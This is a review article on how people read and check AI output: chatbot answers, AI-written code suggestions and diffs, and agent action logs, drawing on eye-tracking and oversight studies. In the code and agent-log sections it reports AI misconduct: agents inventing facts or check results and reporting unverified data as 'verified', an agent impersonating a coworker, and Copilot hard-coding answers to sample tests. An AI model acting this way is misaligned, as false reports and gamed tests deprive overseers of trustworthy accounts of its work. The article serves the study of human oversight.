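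This is compatible with Chang and colleagues' finding that workers tended to spend more time on answers they liked, because a person can spend longer on a good answer overall but less on each word. Long dwell time in a review tool could equally be a sign of approval or doubt, so anyone interpreting it should be careful.

Participants in the laboratory study never looked directly at about half of the words. They may have picked up some of those words while looking at nearby ones, but a reader could easily miss an error as small as a wrong digit or a missing "not" in skipped text.

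The main limit of both studies is that participants judged which answers they preferred. A reader can prefer an answer for its tone or detail without testing any of its claims. Chang and colleagues told workers to ask non-factual questions, and they note that the answers usually had no errors obvious to someone unfamiliar with the topic. Neither team measured how many errors readers caught during the eye tracking. The same caution applies to the research that Brown (2025) describes in *Do not assume that text generated by artificial intelligence is interchangeable*. Readers in that research found AI text easier to skim than human writing, but it held their attention less well.

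### What happens when people check facts

In a separate part of their project, Chang and colleagues ran a small fact-checking exercise. Workers judged answers from Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that makes factual errors. The team thought these errors would be hard to spot at first glance, so it required workers to search the web. For each of two answers, a worker chose one specific claim, found a page that supported or contradicted it, and estimated how many errors the whole answer contained. The task took around ten minutes.

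Even with this procedure, workers often disagreed. Two people rated each answer, and the correlation between their judgements of factual accuracy was 0.33 in one set of comparisons and 0.15 in another (1 would be perfect agreement). Workers could pick different claims to check, which may explain part of the disagreement. There was no answer key, so the results don't show what share of errors workers caught.

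It does show how slow checking is. If the landlord's answer contains 60 checkable claims and each takes three minutes to look up, checking them all would take three hours, compared with sixteen minutes to read the answer. The landlord will almost certainly check only a few, so which claims they choose matters more than how carefully they read the rest.

The evidence on length comes from one small experiment. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman and Zhu (2026) gave 24 people 15 questions adapted from a standard test of critical thinking. Each question came with an LLM's explanation, which varied in length and was sometimes wrong. People answered more accurately when the explanation was correct, and its length then made little difference. When the explanation was wrong, they did best if it was of medium length.

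One possible reason is that a short explanation contains little to criticize and a long one makes errors harder to notice, but the experiment didn't test this. The sample was also small, with 360 answers in total, or about 60 for each combination of length and correctness if the conditions were equally common. Readers judged a single piece of reasoning and didn't have to find a false statement among dozens of true ones.

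Even less is known about the effect of formatting. Chang and colleagues randomly asked the models for bullet points to see whether structure affected gaze, but they report no gaze comparison, only that including the instruction didn't help predict which answer people preferred. None of the studies here measured whether headings or bullet points change how many errors people catch. None of them planted several false claims in a long AI answer and counted how many of those claims reviewers found, which is the figure the landlord would need.

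### Opening the sources

A link in the answer should make it easier to check a claim against its source. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to study answers from nine AI systems and judge their accuracy. The researchers didn't mention the references, so the students had to decide whether to use them. The researchers recorded when a student hovered over a reference, which opens a preview in most of the systems, or clicked through to the source.

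Hover and click rates stayed below 25% for every system. ChatGPT had the highest, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Students still gave most systems an average satisfaction score above 4 out of 5. They often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, even when the system's references were poor.

Unlike the two gaze studies, this one explicitly asked people to judge accuracy. The researchers call its results preliminary, and the click rate is hard to interpret because the main text doesn't specify whether 12% refers to references or to answers. ChatGPT gave 9.5 references per answer on average, so clicking on 12% of them would mean opening about one source per answer. If the figure refers to answers, students opened no sources for 88% of them. The study also didn't report how many wrong answers students accepted, so it can't show whether those who clicked caught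 more errors.

Opening every source would take much longer than reading the answer. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,481 medical questions for which Google showed an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, with its search results. The summaries averaged 283 words, and those with citations averaged 8.5 sources. A person could read such a summary in a minute and a half but would need 17 minutes to open all its sources at two minutes each. Citations were missing from 327 of the summaries, more often when the question was longer, more complex or riskier.

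A reader might take the presence of a link as enough support for a claim. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that several systems gave at least one link in more than 95% of responses when prompted to cite their sources. The paper also points to growing evidence that citations in AI text often don't support the claims beside them. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) concludes that fluent wording and citations can hide factual errors from people evaluating AI answers. A link may therefore make readers who don't open it more confident without helping them catch errors.

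Making sources easier to reach may help. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) tested an interface that lets readers expand a citation in steps, from the claim to an excerpt and then to the evidence the excerpt cites. In a laboratory study, participants wrote substantially better revisions of AI-generated claims than with a tool for chatting with papers, with similar effort. Better revisions suggest that people engaged with the evidence, but don't show how many errors they caught.

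### The Moses illusion

People can miss an error even when they know the relevant fact. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although many know that it was Noah's Ark. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) summarises Erickson and Mattson's original experiments on this "Moses illusion". Participants knew that some questions might be faulty and impossible to answer, but they still answered 52.3% of the faulty ones as if nothing were wrong, despite having the knowledge to spot the mistake.

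Erickson and Mattson then turned the questions into statements that began with the wrong name, such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and asked whether they were true. People now missed 26.5% of the errors. This suggests that errors are easier to notice when the sentence focuses on them, although the change from answering a question to judging a statement may also have helped. In a third experiment, the illusion disappeared when the wrong name was "Nixon", but it was stronger for names more closely related to the right one.

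A common explanation is partial matching: people compare only some of a sentence with what they remember and accept it if enough fits. Moses fits well because he, like Noah, is an Old Testament figure. A rival explanation is that people notice the mistake but politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant.

Reder and Kusbit tested the polite explanation, that people notice a mistake but answer anyway, by telling some participants to point out faulty questions and others to ignore small mistakes. Judging by errors and response times, ignoring the mistakes seemed to be easier. It should have been harder if people always noticed them, since ignoring them adds a step. Speckmann and Unkelbach weakened the explanation further by offering "can't say" as an answer to every question. In their first experiment, participants still answered about half of the faulty questions as if they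 contained no mistake.

The third experiment tested whether people were just not trying. In it, 315 students answered 40 questions, half of them faulty. Some students won money for each correct answer and lost the same amount for each wrong one.

| Money at stake per question | Answered a faulty question as if it were sound | Correctly rejected a faulty question (catch rate) | Wrongly rejected a sound question (false alarm rate) |
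|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 40% | 11% |
| 15 cents | 45% | 43% | 11% |
| 30 cents | 40% | 45% | 11% |

(The remaining answers to faulty questions were "don't know" or a different wrong answer.)

Students with the most money at stake fell for the illusion about 16% less often than those with none at stake, but they still missed many of the mistakes. The decline in "Moses" answers as the stakes rose was statistically significant, although the overall number of correct answers didn't rise reliably. Lack of knowledge explains little of the illusion. In an earlier experiment with 200 online participants, counting only the facts that people could produce when asked directly lowered the illusion rate from 54% to 52%.

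An AI answer can contain the same kind of error. When a model gets a name or date wrong, it often supplies another of the right type, which can seem as plausible as Moses does in a question about the Ark. Experiments have found that people fall for the Moses illusion less often when they are experts or when the text is harder to process. Fluent AI prose might therefore make such errors harder to notice, but this is an inference from experiments that used isolated trivia questions.

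The illusion applies only to readers who know the relevant fact. A lawyer who knows that the notice period is sixty days might still fail to notice that the text says "thirty", but a landlord who doesn't know the law has nothing to check the number against.

*How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) measured people's brain responses to false details in output from models that handle images as well as text. Recognising a false detail involved early attention, then processing of meaning, then memory retrieval. The researchers argue that the brain's response to an anomaly depends on the person becoming aware of it. This would fit partial matching, in which the mismatch never registers, although brain responses alone can't show why someone misses an error.

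Detection rates measured in experiments can also be a poor guide to how well people catch errors in everyday reading, because experiments include so many errors. For example, participants in one condition of *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) judged eight genuine answers, eight false ones and two refusals. A person who knows that many answers are wrong has more reason to be suspicious than someone using a chatbot that is usually right.

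The closest recent test on AI prose is a dissertation, *Detecting Error in AI-Generated Text* (Flores Cruz, 2026), in which people looked for inconsistencies in AI-generated explanatory passages. In the first experiment, whether people thought a human or an AI had written the passage made no significant difference to detection. In an exploratory analysis, reading comprehension and working memory did predict how well people detected errors.

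In the second experiment, the text appeared at 100, 300 or 600 words a minute. People caught more inconsistencies at 100 than at 600, but they were also more willing to report a problem at the slower speed. Speed had no detectable effect on sensitivity, the ability to tell faulty text from sound text. A reader who slows down may therefore report more errors without getting better at judging which passages are wrong.

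## Where reviewers look in code and diffs

Programmers usually see AI-written code either as a suggestion while they type or as a finished change they have to approve. Reviewers can do more with code than with prose, such as run it, jump from a function call to its definition, or look at the tests. An error may be visible only to someone who compares two distant parts of the code, such as a removed permission check and the page that relied on it.

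### Suggestions nobody looks at

Coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot usually show a suggestion as grey text at the cursor, which the programmer can accept with a keystroke or ignore by typing on. Alakmeh, D'Angelo and Fritz (2026), in *An Eye for AI*, tracked the eyes of 35 professional and student developers as they programmed with suggestions like these. The developers never looked at about half of the suggestions. They looked at each of the others for about 0.9 seconds on average, and left more than three-quarters of those unused.

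At the reading speed estimated earlier, 0.9 seconds is enough for about three words of easy prose. But a developer may dismiss one suggestion at a glance and study another for ten seconds, so the average doesn't show how carefully people read the code they accept.

Ignoring a suggestion is mostly harmless, since code that nobody accepts never enters the program. The drawback that Alakmeh and colleagues emphasise is the interruption to the developer's work. Their result also means that a high rejection rate in usage data doesn't necessarily reflect critical judgement. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) cites a study in which developers rejected about 70% of Copilot's suggestions. In the eye-tracking study, though, developers never looked at half or more of the unused suggestions, assuming that they didn't accept any unseen. A log that records only "accepted"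 and "rejected" doesn't distinguish these from suggestions that someone read and turned down.

Acceptance also seems to depend on timing. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes a filter that doesn't request a suggestion when the developer seems unlikely to accept it. The filter predicts this from typing speed, file navigation and editing activity, without inspecting the code. Over four months of ordinary use, the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%, while the filter blocked 35% of low-value requests. Removing 35% of all suggestions, even if developers would have accepted none of them, should have raised the rate only to about 28%. The rest of the increase may have come from developers paying more attention to an assistant that interrupted less, or from differences between the people or periods compared.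 In either case, the higher acceptance rate doesn't mean that developers checked suggestions better.

The danger is that a programmer accepts code without reading it. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Applebaum and colleagues (2026) combine behavioural signals with attention checks to measure whether students evaluate code suggestions, because earlier qualitative studies suggested that they often don't.

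### The effect of an "AI-generated" label

The labelling experiment by Khojah and colleagues is closer to the review of a finished change. Its 32 practitioners, from 20 organisations, each reviewed four Python files presented as pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone must approve. The researchers took the code from versions of two open-source projects from before October 2021 to make sure people had written it. They chose seven segments of 2 to 25 lines and rotated the labels so that some people saw each segment with a label and others saw it without one.

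The label was a comment saying that a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI had generated the code. It included a date and the supposed prompt, and the editor highlighted the whole segment.

The label added about 5 seconds to an average fixation time of 15 seconds on one six-line passage with nested conditions. It added 15 seconds, or 60%, on a 25-line function, which implies a baseline of about 25 seconds. It made almost no difference on segments that took little time without it. The statistical model's main estimate corresponds to about 39% more fixation time, with a 95% interval from 9% to 75%.

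Saccades within a segment, by contrast, were about 1% longer with the label, with an interval from 7% shorter to 11% longer. A large overall change in saccade length is therefore unlikely, although saccades were about one word's width longer in one of the two shortest segments and about one word's width shorter in the other.

Khojah and colleagues attribute the extra looking time to reviewers' belief that an LLM wrote the code. That may be right, but the label also highlighted the segment and gave reviewers a prompt to compare it with, and the unlabelled code had neither. Reviewers might have looked just as long at code with a highlighted comment that named a colleague as the author and included her notes on what the function should do. Testing that would require a matching "human-written" label.

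More importantly, the researchers didn't count how many of the planted faults people found, so it's unclear whether reviewers spent the extra 15 seconds finding a bug, puzzling over harmless code or rereading the same line without result.

### Do short saccades mean careful reading?

The title *Same Scrutiny, More Time* rests on the idea that people's eyes make short jumps (saccades) when they read closely or struggle with difficult material, and longer ones when they scan and skip. This makes saccade length a reasonable measure for comparing two readings of the same code, because line length and indentation are the same in both.

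But the measure doesn't account for rereading. Someone who reads a line three times makes jumps of the same length as someone who reads it once, and most people would call the first reader more thorough. Careful checking can also require long jumps, since a reviewer may have to look back twenty lines to check whether a variable still means the same thing where the program uses it. The 200-millisecond threshold for fixations also adds some noise, because two short jumps with a stop shorter than that between them could look like one long jump.

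Time spent looking may be at least as good a guide. Khojah and colleagues cite a study by Chandrika and colleagues that found a correlation between how long reviewers fixated on buggy code and how many bugs they found. But reviewers who have spotted a bug will probably keep looking at it, so looking longer may not have helped them find more bugs.

A safer reading of the experiment is that people moved through labelled code in steps of the usual size but paused for longer or went back more often.

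### What reviewers did with the prompt

Fourteen of the 32 reviewers said they had used the prompt in the label. Five treated it as a requirement and checked whether the code met it, and their eyes moved back and forth between the two. Seven used it as documentation, reading it before the code to learn what the code was for. The other two used it both ways.

In one segment, the prompt asks for a formula to convert Celsius to Kelvin and the function does that conversion, but the description inside the function says that it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. A reviewer who compares the prompt, code and description has a good chance of noticing the mismatch. One software engineer said they had pointed out a mismatch like this and asked the author which version was intended.

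So the prompt gives a reviewer something to check against, which the landlord reading about notice periods didn't have. But it covers only what somebody thought to ask for. In the customer-records example, the prompt might be "make this page load faster". The new code does that, and nothing in the prompt would lead a reviewer to the missing permission check.

Twelve reviewers also said they used different criteria for labelled code. Those who trusted AI more expected the logic to be sound and concentrated on readability and style, while those who trusted it less concentrated on logic. One test manager in the more trusting group reported paying little attention to AI code unless there was time to spare, but spent longer on the labelled files than on the unlabelled ones. In SEEV terms, trust seems to have affected which errors reviewers considered worth looking for more than how long they looked.

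The other twenty said the label had not changed their approach. They still tended to glance at the prompt or the labelled code, which the researchers describe as an instinctive check for obvious problems.

### People who knew that Copilot wrote the code

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, measured both gaze and results. They gave 28 people, mostly students, three small Java programs containing code written by Copilot, and allowed twenty minutes to check and repair each one. The researchers had chosen prompts that led Copilot to make typical mistakes, and the programs contained twelve bugs in total. They told half the participants that Copilot had written the code. They told the other 14 nothing about its source, and 11 of them didn't realise it came from an LLM.

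One of the programs managed a zoo, and a prompt asked for code to create a lion from just its name. Copilot's code gave the lion feathers, an obvious error. It also set the wrong default conservation status, which a participant could catch only by knowing the instructions.

People who knew about Copilot fixed 58% of the bugs, compared with 45% for the others. Of the twelve bugs, they did better on eight, equally well on three and worse on one. They also fixated for longer, 254 seconds per task compared with 207. Average saccade length was about 110 pixels in both groups.

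This matches the gaze pattern Khojah and colleagues found with their label, which was more looking time and no clear change in saccade length. Here, the group that looked for longer also fixed more bugs, so unchanged saccade length is weak evidence that the extra time in the labelling experiment was wasted.

This result is quite tentative, however, because the groups were small and the difference in bugs fixed only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.042) in a study that made many comparisons. The informed group also used Copilot more often during the repairs, about 11 times per task compared with 6. The difference in Copilot use could be chance, but if it's real, some of the improvement may have come from Copilot's help and not from closer reading.

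Fixing a bug also differs from catching one in review. The participants knew the code might need repair and could test it, and they ran the program about seven times per task on average. A reviewer who approves a diff by reading it gets no such warning and no evidence from running the code.

Tang and colleagues conclude that knowing the code's origin made people concentrate more on the prompts, which appeared as comments in the code. Their figures don't support this well. The informed group had a higher ratio of time on code to time on comments (0.233 compared with 0.179), which would mean they spent relatively less time on the prompts. It would also mean that both groups looked at comments for more than four times as long as code, which is hard to believe. The ratio is probably inverted, which would fit the conclusion, but the difference could still easily be due to chance (p = 0.093).

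### Labels for machines, urgent work and senior authors

*Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (Bertram, Hong and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of a machine label before Copilot existed. Participants reviewed patches. According to Tang and colleagues, automatic repair tools had created all of them, but the researchers labelled some as human work. Khojah and colleagues report that reviewers who saw the machine label shifted their gaze from the code to the tests. Saccade length did not differ significantly.

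Shifting attention to the tests is sensible if they cover whatever might be wrong, but otherwise it could make the review worse. In the customer-records change, all the tests pass, and a reviewer who spends more time on them has less time to notice the removed line.

Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) note in *An Eye for Trust* that Bertram's participants preferred the patches labelled as human, partly for readability and style. But the participants were also more comfortable giving a critical task to an automated repair tool. Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) likewise found in *Biases and Differences in Code Review* that the apparent author affected how people reviewed code of the same quality. According to Tang and colleagues' summary of that study, participants were more likely to accept changes from women and less likely to accept them from machines.

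Yabesi and colleagues tested labels that had nothing to do with AI. Their 37 students each reviewed six patches to a Java program for drawing charts, with ten minutes for each. A bug report gave the patch a high or low priority and named its author as either a "Senior Developer" on $100 an hour or a "Developer" on $40. (One sentence in the methods and one figure caption describe a different experiment, in which people got help from Copilot or a colleague, but the results concern only the priority and author labels.)

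Students spent more time on patches labelled high priority and looked more at the relevant tests. They looked more at the methods the patch affected when it was labelled low priority or its author was labelled as senior. Most said that neither label affected whether they accepted a patch, and acceptance rates didn't differ significantly. But they rated the high-priority patches as better overall, even though the researchers had controlled for quality.

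| Comparison | Total fixation time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LLM label or no label (Khojah and colleagues) | Up to 60% longer with the label | Faults found not counted |
| Told about Copilot or not (Tang and colleagues) | 254 s or 207 s per task | Fixed 58% or 45% of bugs |
| High or low priority (Yabesi and colleagues) | 271 s or 236 s per patch | 70% or 63% correct |
| Senior or junior author (Yabesi and colleagues) | 257 s or 252 s per patch | 68% or 65% correct |

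Yabesi and colleagues conclude that the priority labels changed how reviewers looked at the code but not how accurately they reviewed it. The experiment was too small to show that accuracy stayed the same. If the labels were evenly split, each accounted for about 111 reviews, and the true difference in accuracy could plausibly be anything from 5 points in favour of low priority to 19 points in favour of high priority. The study could easily have missed a ten-point gain in accuracy, which would be enough to make a label well worth using.

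### Untidy code attracts attention

Some features of code attract reviewers' attention regardless of who wrote it. In *Effects of Coding Norm Violations on Visual Effort*, programmers reviewed a Java file after researchers had introduced problems with its readability and organisation. Their fixations became longer and more frequent. Incorrect capitalisation and misused declarations (the statements that introduce variables) got the most attention.

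A program can work well with some of these style problems. Logic errors may attract less attention. In a study by Park and colleagues, cited by Khojah and colleagues, the code's logical correctness had no effect on total review time. Reducing nesting, which makes code easier to read, shortened fixations.

If untidy code makes reviewers slow down, they could check tidy AI code too quickly. In the Copilot study, 11 of the 28 participants said the generated code had good style and readability, and some thought it was better than human code in this respect. But it also contained some very strange mistakes. In a path-finding task, Copilot had hard-coded the answers to the sample tests, and several people wasted time looking for a deeper meaning in the numbers. The sample tests would not catch this silent defect, although here the odd-looking numbers made it noticeable.

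Reviewers may also treat odd code as a warning sign when they know an AI wrote it. A game developer in the labelling experiment said that a human would probably have a reason for writing something strangely complex, but that it immediately looked suspicious in an AI-written function. This suspicion could help reviewers catch needless complexity, but not a simple, well-named function that does the wrong thing.

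### The order of the files

Popular code review tools generally list the files in a diff alphabetically. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) analysed comments on 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that files shown earlier got more comments, even after they adjusted for factors such as the number of lines added.

Comments are an imperfect measure of caught errors, partly because a reviewer who finds the same problem in several files may mention it only in the first. So the researchers also ran an experiment in which they planted two unrelated defects in two files, asked 106 people to review the change, and swapped the files' positions for half of them.

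File position made no difference to whether reviewers found one defect, but the odds of finding the other were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first. If half of reviewers found that defect when its file came first, about 26% would find it when the file came last.

Position mattered for only one of the defects, perhaps because some errors are easy to spot even in a hurried reading while others require working through the logic. This is a guess based on just two defects. The participants were also reviewing ordinary code with no AI involved, though it's hard to see why position wouldn't matter in an AI-written diff too.

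Alphabetical order has no connection with risk. If the missing permission check was in a file called "access", the reviewer would probably see it near the start. In a file called "views", it would come near the end, after hundreds of lines about something else. Reviewers can open files in any order, but this only helps if they know which file matters.

### Reading the whole change first

People often read through all of the code before they examine any part of it closely. In *Analyzing Individual Performance of Source Code Review Using Reviewers' Eye Movement*, Uwano and colleagues (2006) recorded five people reviewing six short programs and called this first pass a "scan". Reviewers who spent too little time on the scan tended to take longer to find the defect.

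In *An Eye-Tracking Study on the Role of Scan Time in Finding Source Code Defects*, Sharif, Falcone and Maletic (2012) partly repeated the experiment with more participants and a wider range of skill. Scan time again correlated with the time needed to find a defect, and also with how much people looked at the lines containing it.

The first pass probably helps because reviewers learn what the program is supposed to do and where to look next. But participants chose how long to scan, so those who scanned longer may have been better reviewers to begin with. Both studies also focus on how quickly people found defects, but for a reviewer who will stop after ten minutes, it matters more whether they find the defect at all.

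People still describe a similar approach with AI-written code. Eleven participants in the Copilot study said they first read all the code to understand what it did, then searched for the cause of a bug. Most reviewers in the labelling experiment said they worked from top to bottom and followed the execution path when they reached a function call.

This is easy in a 77-line file. In a large diff, the reviewer sees only the changed lines and a little surrounding code, so reading from top to bottom doesn't show the whole program. Following the execution path may require reading code outside the diff. The early studies can't show whether a first pass still helps under those conditions.

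### Longer changes

The looking times in the labelling experiment give a rough estimate of how long a reviewer would spend looking at a large change. Without the label, people spent about one second per line on the 25-line function and two and a half seconds per line on the six-line passage with nested conditions. At those rates, the 400-line customer-records change would take 7 to 17 minutes and a 2,000-line change would take 33 to 83 minutes. These estimates include only fixation time, not time spent running the code or writing comments.

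AI tools seem to be making code changes longer. Faros AI (2025), which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reported in *The AI Productivity Paradox Research Report* that heavier AI use was associated with a 154% increase in average pull request size, equivalent to a 160-line change growing to about 400 lines. This is a correlation, and teams that adopt AI quickly may differ in other ways. The figure also describes changes by developers who use AI, not code that an AI wrote alone. Khojah and colleagues are still worried about size, because LLMs can now write whole files and alter several parts of a program at once, and the extra time reviewers spent on labelled code was greatest where the code was more complex.

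A longer change probably also makes the position problem worse, since more of the files come late in the list. If reviewers spend the same time on every pull request, one that is two and a half times as long gets 40% as much time per line. The loss may be smaller than this suggests, because some lines, such as repeated boilerplate, need no attention. None of these experiments varied the length of an AI-written diff and counted the errors reviewers caught.

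Khojah and colleagues suggest that company policies limit the size of AI-generated code and ask for review before the blocks grow large and complex. Smaller changes would give reviewers less to read at once and fewer files at the end of the list. But splitting the work could hide a problem that depends on two changes together. If one pull request moves the permission check to a new function and the next deletes that function as unused, each may look harmless to someone who sees only that diff.

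## Which parts of an agent's action log get read

A diff shows what an agent changed, but not what it looked up, misread or gave up on. The action log can show these, but it is usually much longer than the result. Three recent studies asked people to supervise agents or to describe how they supervise them. None used eye tracking, so the studies are better evidence of which parts of the log people opened and relied on than of what they looked at.

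### What a log contains

Magentic-UI is a Microsoft system in which an agent browses the web, runs code and handles files while a person supervises. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, describe a display with five main parts:

- The plan lists the steps the agent proposes before it starts, and the user can edit them.
- A text entry describes each action the agent takes.
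- Summaries cover groups of actions and appear when the user collapses a step of the plan.
- A second panel shows the browser, live while the agent works and afterwards as a series of screenshots. An icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot.
- The final answer gives the result with a short account of the process.

The text of an action log doesn't always match what the browser shows. In one test, a participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order, and the log's text recorded three items going into the cart. The participant read and believed this, but the cart in the browser held only two. Text entries are the agent's own account of its actions, so a reviewer who reads all of them can still miss an error that a screenshot of the cart would show.

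### Opening the log only when the answer looks odd

This test was part of the first of the team's three studies; the other two tried out different displays. The 12 participants worked for a large technology firm and knew about agents but had never used Magentic-UI. In an hour-long session, they ran three set tasks at the same time, then one of their own, and thought aloud as they went. The researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors.

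| Task | Wrong, out of completed attempts | Most common error |
|---|---|---|
| Put a particular pizza in the cart | 1 of 9 | An item missing from the cart |
| List a website's tuna appetizers | 5 of 10 | The agent didn't scroll to the appetizer section |
| Work out the savings from aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent guessed a ticket price |

Most participants read the log selectively. Four concentrated on the final result, and another four checked further only when something in the output looked unlikely or wrong. Seven used the screenshots at some point, seven watched the live browser and six read the text. Nine complained that the material was wordy, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful parts.

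Waiting for the answer to look odd saves time, but a silent defect gives the reviewer no reason to open the log.

In the aquarium task, for example, the agent had to work out how much a family with two adults and children aged five and two would save over four visits by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. It had to find several prices, add them up and compare the totals. In six of the twelve attempts, it couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. If it guessed $5 too high for the five-year-old's daily ticket, the saving would be $20 too high, and nothing about the total would look strange.

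Three of the six participants whose agent had guessed noticed the guess, but none of the three arrived at the correct answer. Six people are enough for only a very rough estimate of the catch rate. Only two participants noticed another of the agent's assumptions, that the family lived outside Washington State. One noticed because the agent raised it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

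Some people saw a problem and accepted it. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said this "kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust it.

The failure rates may be higher than in ordinary use, since the tasks were difficult and people ran three at once. They also reflect the combined performance of the person and the agent, because participants could edit the plan or try again. Most still ended up with a wrong figure for the aquarium.

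### Where errors begin

Whether reviewers should start with the answer depends partly on where errors enter the log. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. For each run, they recorded the origin, which is the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the median origin was 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the origin and the point where the failure surfaced was 67% of the run.

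In 40 of the 95 runs, the problem started when an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information. In 25, it started when an agent made something up, such as a fact or the result of a check it never ran.

In 68 runs (72%), the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent noted that the distances it was using to check some gyms were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified, so a person who read only that report would have no reason to doubt it.

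The team had Claude, Anthropic's language model, annotate the logs, giving each log to a separate instance with about four pages of written instructions. They have no figure for agreement between human annotators, so their main check was to compare Claude's annotations with labels that people had already given the 88 runs. Those labels mark the decisive mistake, the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. The step Claude marked as the origin was within one step of the human label in 52 runs (59%). Across all 88 runs, it was earlier than the label in 37 and later in 11.

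Agreement within one step means less in a short log because it is more likely to happen by chance. In a nine-step run, the median length for one of the systems, two steps chosen at random would be that close about 31% of the time. The model's agreement for that system was 66%. For the other system, with a median of 33 steps, it was 45%, compared with about 9% by chance. The model's choices were therefore much better than chance for both systems, but they are less reliable in the longer logs, where reviewers most need to know where to look. The model also chose a step before the reference step more often than one after it. This is expected from the two definitions, since the first deviation can come before the decisive mistake, but a bias toward early steps would produce the same pattern.

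The logs were fairly short. Two-thirds of the 88 came from the nine-step system, and nine steps are few enough to read in full. The team also left out logs of more than 200,000 characters, which would take around three hours to read. For longer work, some support comes from a study of 1,794 coding-agent runs, cited by Wang and colleagues, where the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later.

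### Reading from the end

Together, the two studies suggest that people often start reading far from where the error began. In a 180-step log, an error that began 18% of the way through would start at about step 32, so a reviewer working backwards from the answer would have to go through almost 150 steps to reach it.

The last steps can also mislead a reviewer. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the last 81 of its 98 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A reviewer who starts at the end would think the problem was a coworker who was slow to reply.

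This is an inference from two separate studies. Wang and colleagues had no human reviewers, and the Magentic-UI team didn't report the step at which each error began. The tasks were at least similar, since the Magentic-UI team based theirs on AssistantBench, a set of web-research questions that also supplied some of the failed runs. A direct test would give reviewers the same faulty logs, have half start at the beginning and half at the end, and compare how many errors each group caught.

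Some failures happen at the end. In 26 of 58 runs of a system called Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the program running the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The researchers found these cases with a text search, so the count doesn't depend on Claude's annotations. The crash is obvious from the last few steps of the log, but a reviewer who read only the final answer would miss it.

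A reviewer who starts at the beginning doesn't yet know which facts the answer will depend on. A wrong decision at step 32 may look reasonable until a later result contradicts it. A reviewer who finds the contradiction may not need to find where the error began. In 32 of the 68 runs with contrary evidence, that evidence was already present when the error entered, and in the others it appeared later. But since all the runs had failed, the study can't show how often successful logs contain similar but harmless contradictions. A reviewer who looks for contradictions could raise many false alarms.

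As a compromise, a reviewer could take one figure from the answer and search the log for where it first appears. In the aquarium task, searching for the youth price might lead straight to the point where the agent failed to find it. The model's annotations give this idea some support. They identify keeping a source for every stored fact as the most direct safeguard in 20 of the 95 runs, more than any other control, but nobody reran the agents to test this.

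### Looking only where the agent looked

A log doesn't reliably show what the agent overlooked. In the tuna task, the agent often failed to scroll to the appetizer section, so a reviewer checking its screenshots might see the section's heading but not the recipes below it.

People supervising an agent as it works can have the same problem. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025; a different Tang and Chen from those in the Copilot study) studied this with 22 participants, who didn't know the study was about manipulation. Each participant did eight tasks alone on websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes or an extra item slipped into the shopping cart. For another eight tasks, they supervised OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, by watching a recording they could pause or skip.

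The screen showed the agent's plan as text beside its actions in the browser. Most participants shifted their attention between the two, although some relied only on the plan. Eight described switching back and forth, often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen had to work out why the agent had made its choices, which left them less attention for the web page. Four said they had looked only at the product the agent selected, and another said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones."

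Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when they supervised the agent and 59% when they worked alone. With about 176 tasks in each condition, the difference could easily be due to chance. The recording may also have caused some of the narrowing, because participants couldn't scroll down or open another tab. Screenshots in a finished log have the same limitation.

People nonetheless avoided the manipulation more often when supervising. Avoidance rates were higher for ten of the sixteen designs, equal for four and lower for two. (The paper's text reports 14 improvements, but its table shows ten.) Tang and colleagues attribute this to caution, as participants often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as agreeing to terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Operator's requests for approval before some sensitive steps also helped. A supervisor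 can therefore avoid harm without noticing the manipulation, which is no longer possible for someone who reads the log after the task has finished.

### The shortcuts developers describe

People who use agents at work report similar habits. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All of them used software agents at least weekly, and 12 worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked.

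Most developers said they never made a point of looking at the agent's reasoning while it worked, and the few who checked the log only glanced at it. Some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. The researchers suspect that developers gave the log little attention because the tasks were small. The developers divided their work into pieces that an agent could finish quickly, which made it fairly easy to skip the log and review the result.

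When they reviewed finished work, developers used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
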